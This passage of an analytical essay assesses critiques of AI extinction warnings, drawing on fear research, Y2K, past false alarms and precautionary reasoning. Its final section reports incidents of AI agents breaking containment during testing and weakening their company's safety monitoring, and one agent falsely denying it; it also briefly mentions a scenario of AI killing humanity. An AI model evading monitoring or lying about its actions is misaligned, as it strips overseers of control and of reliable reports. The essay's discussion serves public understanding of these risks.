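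So people who read about extinction don't seem to stop caring about bias. But critics who talk of distraction are often referring to what governments and funders do, which online experiments cannot test. Participants read a few headlines and answer questions soon afterwards, without having to give anything up. Legislatures, by contrast, have limited time for hearings, and foundations have limited budgets. A member of parliament could worry about both kinds of harm and still have time for only one bill.

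Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this institutional version of the argument. On their account, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks;
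- it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on possible future developments.

Another premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of AI today if it has these effects. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and prompted the worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives were prominent among the signatories of the extinction statement, but academics, politicians and people from civil society signed it too.

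Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The reasoning is explicit enough for sceptics to check. Its weak point is that talk of extinction may have attracted money even if there is no evidence that it did, and the marketing argument gives some reason to suspect so. To settle the matter, someone would have to trace grants, hearings and bills over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings, which is difficult. For example, Open Philanthropy's spending on "rogue AI" counts as a diversion only if the money would otherwise have gone to problems such as biased algorithms, and given its priorities, Open Philanthropy might have spent it on pandemics or malaria.

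### Does fear make people passive?

A large body of research, most of it about health, is relevant to Furedi's claim that fear paralyses people. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies of messages that try to persuade people by frightening them. Their meta-analysis covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

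Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the danger and that doing so would help. They were also more effective when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated. Gerjo Kok and colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers had read too much into such evidence, and that threats change behaviour only when people feel able to act. If they are right, Furedi's worry has some basis, but he should criticise fear without a remedy rather than fear in general.

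AI extinction warnings often lack a remedy that ordinary people can use. A smoker can stop smoking, but a bus driver who believes that AI may kill everyone has no obvious next step except to vote or write to a politician. Warnings about AI are therefore probably less effective than warnings about cigarettes. A message that ends with a specific political demand might work better.

The most direct evidence on AI messages comes from people who want to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame people's avoidance of thoughts about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of a connection to their own lives. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and say their own message tests confirm this. The team works for campaigning,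 communications and policy organisations, so it knows the practical problem but also has a professional interest in finding better messages. Even if messages about existential risk fail to mobilise people, they do not necessarily paralyse them.

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI would probably end humanity, but 25 per cent thought so and still left AI off their list of the two most important issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and listed AI, or one in thirteen of those who expected it. Among all voters, 6 per cent listed AI, so, allowing for rounding, people who expect extinction are hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a leading issue. Furedi could call this resignation, but it looks more like a belief held without much feeling. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters while they don't see AI's effects in their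 own lives.

Americans also don't seem resigned when pollsters ask about policy. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, though, so voting or campaigning for such measures would be stronger evidence that they aren't resigned.

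The evidence clearly contradicts only one of the critique's predictions, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The claim that fear exceeds the danger holds only in a limited sense, for the quarter or so of voters who are far more pessimistic than the typical researcher. Research on health warnings counts against the idea that fear generally makes people passive, but nobody has properly tested whether AI warnings that offer no remedy do. The claims that the media created the fear and that the warnings have taken money or lawmakers' time away from other problems also remain untested.

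## Can the critique judge a danger that is uncertain but catastrophic?

In a 2009 law review article, Furedi discussed dangers that, like extinction, nobody can quantify. He concluded that the problem is how people reason about them.

### Probabilities and worst cases

Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, contrasted probabilistic and possibilistic thinking. Probabilistic thinking means judging a danger by how likely it is, as far as the evidence allows. Possibilistic thinking means judging it by the worst that could happen, whether or not anyone can estimate the likelihood. Furedi thought Western governments were drifting toward possibilistic thinking, and that this made the whole future look frightening, because it is always possible to imagine everything going wrong.

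Furedi's main charge is that worst-case reasoning turns ignorance into a reason to act. When evidence is missing, a probabilistic thinker looks for some, while a possibilistic thinker acts at once in case the worst is true. In February 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That October President Bush said the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. The United States invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. Furedi points out that European officials defended environmental rules in similar language, and that in Iraq this supposedly cautious reasoning led to war. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly warned in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) that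 people who can't wait for a smoking gun act as if the gun were about to go off, and so risk escalation. Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on data centres is open to the same objection.

Iraq is a good example of worst-case thinkers ignoring evidence, since United Nations inspectors searched the country in the months before the invasion and found no weapons stockpiles. The example is less useful for dangers that nobody can inspect. Furedi quotes the political theorist David Runciman, who wrote that refusing to weigh a risk makes sense only if "some risks are entirely off the scale of our experience of danger". Terrorism is not off the scale, and Furedi adds that treating it that way gives terrorists the power they want. Neither point applies to extinction by AI, because extinction is outside all human experience and a badly designed AI system gains nothing from people's fear of it. The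 extinction warnings therefore fall under Runciman's exception, and Furedi offers no argument about risks of that kind.

The American sociologist Lee Clarke thinks people should do more worst-case thinking. *Worst Cases* (Clarke 2005) stresses consequences over probabilities, and its publisher's description says that fear and dread have become too rare. Furedi uses Clarke as a main opponent and makes him sound more extreme than he is. In an interview about the book, Clarke said he wanted possibilistic thinking to balance probabilistic thinking. He thinks it reasonable for airline passengers to keep in mind both that a crash is very unlikely and that a serious failure in mid-air would probably kill them. People who buy life insurance do not expect to die today, yet nobody calls them irrational. Clarke had also described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina caused it in 2005.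 He said that engineers knew how to prevent the flood and that social scientists knew how many residents would stay behind.

Clarke's examples show that a small chance of a great loss can justify preparation, but not that people can do without probabilities. Insurers set premiums from death rates, and Clarke himself says Katrina was "predictable and predicted". He also advises moving resources to neighbourhoods, because the person in the next cubicle will be the real rescuer. This assumes that somebody survives, so it doesn't help with extinction, where only prevention is useful.

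### The millennium bug

Furedi's other case was the millennium bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of companies would suffer a critical software failure, and the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni warned of famine in America. Organisations spent about $300 billion on preparations, and the new year began quietly. Furedi concluded that precautionary thinking had mainly turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic threat, but he did not ask what the repairs had prevented.

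The Australian economist John Quiggin suspects that most Y2K precautions prevented little. In *Y2K*, he recalls that governments advised travellers to avoid Italy and Russia and pulled non-essential staff out of embassies. Yet countries, schools and small businesses that had done almost nothing fared as well as everyone else. In 1999 Quiggin was on the board of a government body with no date-critical systems, where the recommended precautions included checking the microwave ovens. He argued that year for "fix on failure", which means repairing most systems only when they go wrong, and an official American report later reached the same conclusion about small businesses.

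Defenders of the repairs have two replies. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies sent their patches worldwide, so careless users benefited from the work of careful ones. Newsday adds that many other countries depended less on computers than the United States. Some faults also got through. In January 2000, according to Gulf Times, software that had worked for a decade in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 received wrong results from Down's syndrome tests, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Nobody caught the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

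On this evidence, the Y2K fault was real and the predictions of collapse were badly inflated. An IT manager in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* estimated that about 70 per cent of the concern was unfounded, but thought that banks and hospitals had to check anyway. Nobody can say much more than that, because hardly anyone evaluated the work. For example, the Australian Senate wrote only five pages on a programme that had cost $12 billion.

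Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. To tell them apart, one needs to know what happened to people who took no precautions. The columnist George Pitcher, who worked on the millennium bug in the British Cabinet Office, treats it as both. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) includes it in a history of apocalyptic warnings that came to nothing, then explains that nothing happened "because we were on top of it".

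Quiggin's case is persuasive because it compares countries that prepared for the Y2K bug with countries that didn't. No such comparison is possible for extinction, since there is no second humanity that could skip the precautions. Nor could anyone wait for the failure and fix it afterward. The Y2K bug also had a known cause, a known repair and a deadline, which AI extinction lacks, and engineers carried out the repair. These differences make it a poor precedent for dismissing AI warnings.

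### Do earlier false alarms count against this one?

The false-alarm argument is that a new prediction of doom is probably wrong because earlier ones were. James A. Lewis, who wrote the CSIS commentary, cites The New Republic's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and claims from the early 1970s that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, whereas Covid killed 7 million in three years. This is a poor example of a false alarm, because a pandemic began within months and the World Health Organization later estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war threatened humanity's existence, which means that a catastrophe can fail to happen even though the danger was real.

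Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, by Ben Landau-Taylor, presented a more careful version in April 2026. It traces popular fear of technological doom to the years just after the First World War. In the early 1930s the British statesman Stanley Baldwin expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. That war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. Later the fear of nuclear weapons moved from blast to fallout and then to nuclear winter, as each mechanism came to look weaker. In Landau-Taylor's view, people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then lose interest. He thinks each prediction should still be judged on its merits, but that the demand for such stories is a reason to insist on a complete argument. His list is flawed, however, because it includes toxic pollution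 among the failed predictions of doom, even though he explains that wealthy countries ended most of it by requiring cleaner technology.

Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of extinction fears, is milder still. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), he describes how Winston Churchill, H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane all feared in the 1920s that science would destroy the species. He thinks such panics do harm when people become certain of doom, because certainty excuses them from acting. But he says that some past fears had a real basis, and he notes that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare within a year of Churchill's warning about gas and other new weapons. He wants governments to take AI risk seriously.

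Which warnings appear on a list of false alarms depends on when someone writes it. Furedi's *In 2008, let us challenge the Politics of Apocalypse* (December 2007) complained that talk of bird flu, terrorism and global warming was distracting people from real problems such as the credit crunch. Global Dashboard's *Frank Furedi’s apocalypse now* (2008) replied that a year earlier he would probably have put "looming financial meltdown" among the scares. That is a guess about Furedi, but people do stop thinking of a warning as an alarm once it comes true.

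Even if every past alarm was false, a simple calculation still gives the next one some chance of being true. Suppose, for illustration, that people have raised 20 alarms about the end of the world and all were false. According to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, if s out of n alarms were true, the chance that the next one is true is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. The rule starts by treating every possible rate of true alarms, from none to all, as equally likely. Each false alarm makes the high rates less likely, and 1/22 is the average of all the rates after 20 false alarms, weighted by how likely each rate then is.

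By coincidence, this estimate is close to the 5 per cent that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Even if every past alarm was false, it leaves a chance of disaster that few people would accept when boarding a plane. But the figure depends on how many false alarms the person compiling the list includes. Five would give 14 per cent and a hundred would give 1 per cent. A sceptic could also fairly object to the starting point, since the rule gives the first alarm an even chance of being true.

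The calculation assumes that the alarms are alike and that nobody has any other evidence, and neither assumption holds for AI. We can learn little from a forecast of famine in 1964 about whether engineers can control a machine more capable than they are. Specific evidence can also easily outweigh the record. If the evidence about AI were five times as likely to appear if the alarm is true as if it is false, the chance that the alarm is true would rise from 1 in 22 to about 1 in 5. If the evidence pointed equally strongly the other way, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100. deBoer objects in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that everyone who predicted the end times thought they were smarter than their predecessors. No doubt they did, but their predictions have to be checked against evidence other than their confidence.

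The record has another bias, because only survivors can read it. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets faced 20 dangers in turn, each with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 122 planets would still have inhabitants at the end. The survivors on each could truthfully say that all 20 alarms had been false. From that record, Laplace's rule would put the chance of extinction from the next danger at 4.5 per cent, less than half the true figure. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors can correct for this bias.

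The bias does not apply to every failed prophecy. Famines and oil shortages leave plenty of witnesses, so most of the CSIS list is fair evidence that people who predict such things exaggerate. Survivors can also learn about the risk of a catastrophe from smaller disasters and near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Anyone estimating the risk of nuclear war should count that incident, even though no war followed.

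### What a good forecasting record adds

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) instead uses the track record against the sceptics. He asks readers to choose between experts who sound reasonable but keep being wrong and experts who sound insane but keep being right. His main example of the second group is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. His example of a sceptic is the technology critic Ed Zitron. Bregman reports that an engineer checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong.

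Bregman is comparing one side's best forecaster with one of the other side's worst. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a fairer comparison in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved that score in July 2025. This is one question from one tournament, but it shows that good general forecasters badly underestimated AI at least once.

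The record matters because critics such as Norman Lewis dismissed the warnings partly because they thought AI was nowhere near capable enough to be dangerous. Those critics should now take the rest of the argument more seriously.

Being able to forecast AI's capabilities doesn't mean being able to forecast extinction. Bregman says the successful forecasters looked at a graph of progress and assumed the line would keep rising, but nobody has such a graph for extinction. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman says the world is running five months ahead of the scenario, but he is measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario could be right about that speed and still be wrong about what the systems would do with their abilities. Harper's interwar writers are a precedent, because they foresaw a weapon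 that humanity has so far survived. Churchill in 1924 imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a town, and Haldane foresaw the destructive power of the atom.

Williams remains sceptical that AI will transform the world as fast as people alarmed about it expect, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he says he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and that the chance that these people are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This seems a better way to use the record of false alarms than dismissing the warnings because of it.

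### Numbers and tiny chances

Landau-Taylor thinks someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent only appears to be doing what Furedi asks. He thinks people feed wild assumptions into elaborate models, and that behind the graphs are experts who "just kind of feel a vibe that it's happening soon". He's right that nobody can earn a track record in predicting extinction. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10 per cent against hundreds of days, but an extinction forecaster gets at most one result, and no one would be left to record it if extinction happened.

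The number is therefore a guess, but it can still be more useful than "it could happen". A forecaster can break it into steps, such as whether companies will build systems more capable than people, whether those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and whether people could stop them. Others can then dispute a particular step, and the forecaster can lower the total when evidence goes against it. A person who can name nothing that would change the figure is still thinking possibilistically, even though they give a percentage. Some critics reason the same way. James Lewis writes that the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not", which amounts to a probability near zero that he doesn't derive from anything.

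Tiny probabilities cause a different problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people equals eight expected deaths, which would justify a modest precaution. But if one also counts the ten million billion future people who might live if humanity survives, the same chance equals ten million expected deaths, and almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of such an event from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the policy ends up depending on a made-up number. The same reasoning can also be used against a ban, because banning AI has some tiny chance of costing humanity the invention that would have saved it. Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. It is a good objection to warnings that rely on tiny probabilities, but it has no force against someone who claims the chance is one in twenty. The argument then has to be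 about whether that estimate is right.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The precautionary principle was meant for cases in which people lack good probabilities, and what it requires depends heavily on its wording. Vlek compares several versions in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration is mild, because it covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

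The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the principle bars taking risks without proof of safety. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Iraq fits his objection well, since American officials dwelt much more on the worst that could follow from waiting than from invading.

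In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein still supported precaution but proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities. Under this rule, people would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while considering the precaution's costs and the dangers it creates.

His rule would support some of the warners' demands about AI much better than others. If companies must test powerful systems before release, the worst likely result is delay. People could die if that delay held up a medical advance, but it would not end civilisation. Airstrikes on data centres could start a war between nuclear powers, and worldwide surveillance could entrench a tyranny. Furedi's complaint that worst-case thinkers ignore the dangers of their own remedies is therefore a strong objection to airstrikes and surveillance, but a weak one to testing.

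Evidence about mechanisms can reduce the uncertainty. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation of that September "absurd and irresponsible". He had recently discussed a viral account, written like science fiction, of a real incident in which OpenAI agents broke containment during testing and carried out a hack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. ABC News reported two more that month, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

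Such cases count against the claim that the warnings are pure speculation. They show that AI agents sometimes do what their developers did not want and get around controls while doing it, which is one of the steps extinction would require. This is knowledge, which Furedi asked for in place of imagination. But nobody can calculate a rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, and the count may rise simply because companies look harder, as Glassner suspected of the road-rage figures. The cases also do not show that an agent could kill billions of people, or that it would keep trying once people began to resist. People discovered these failures, which is mildly reassuring about the agents they caught but is not evidence about any agent that hid its behaviour successfully.
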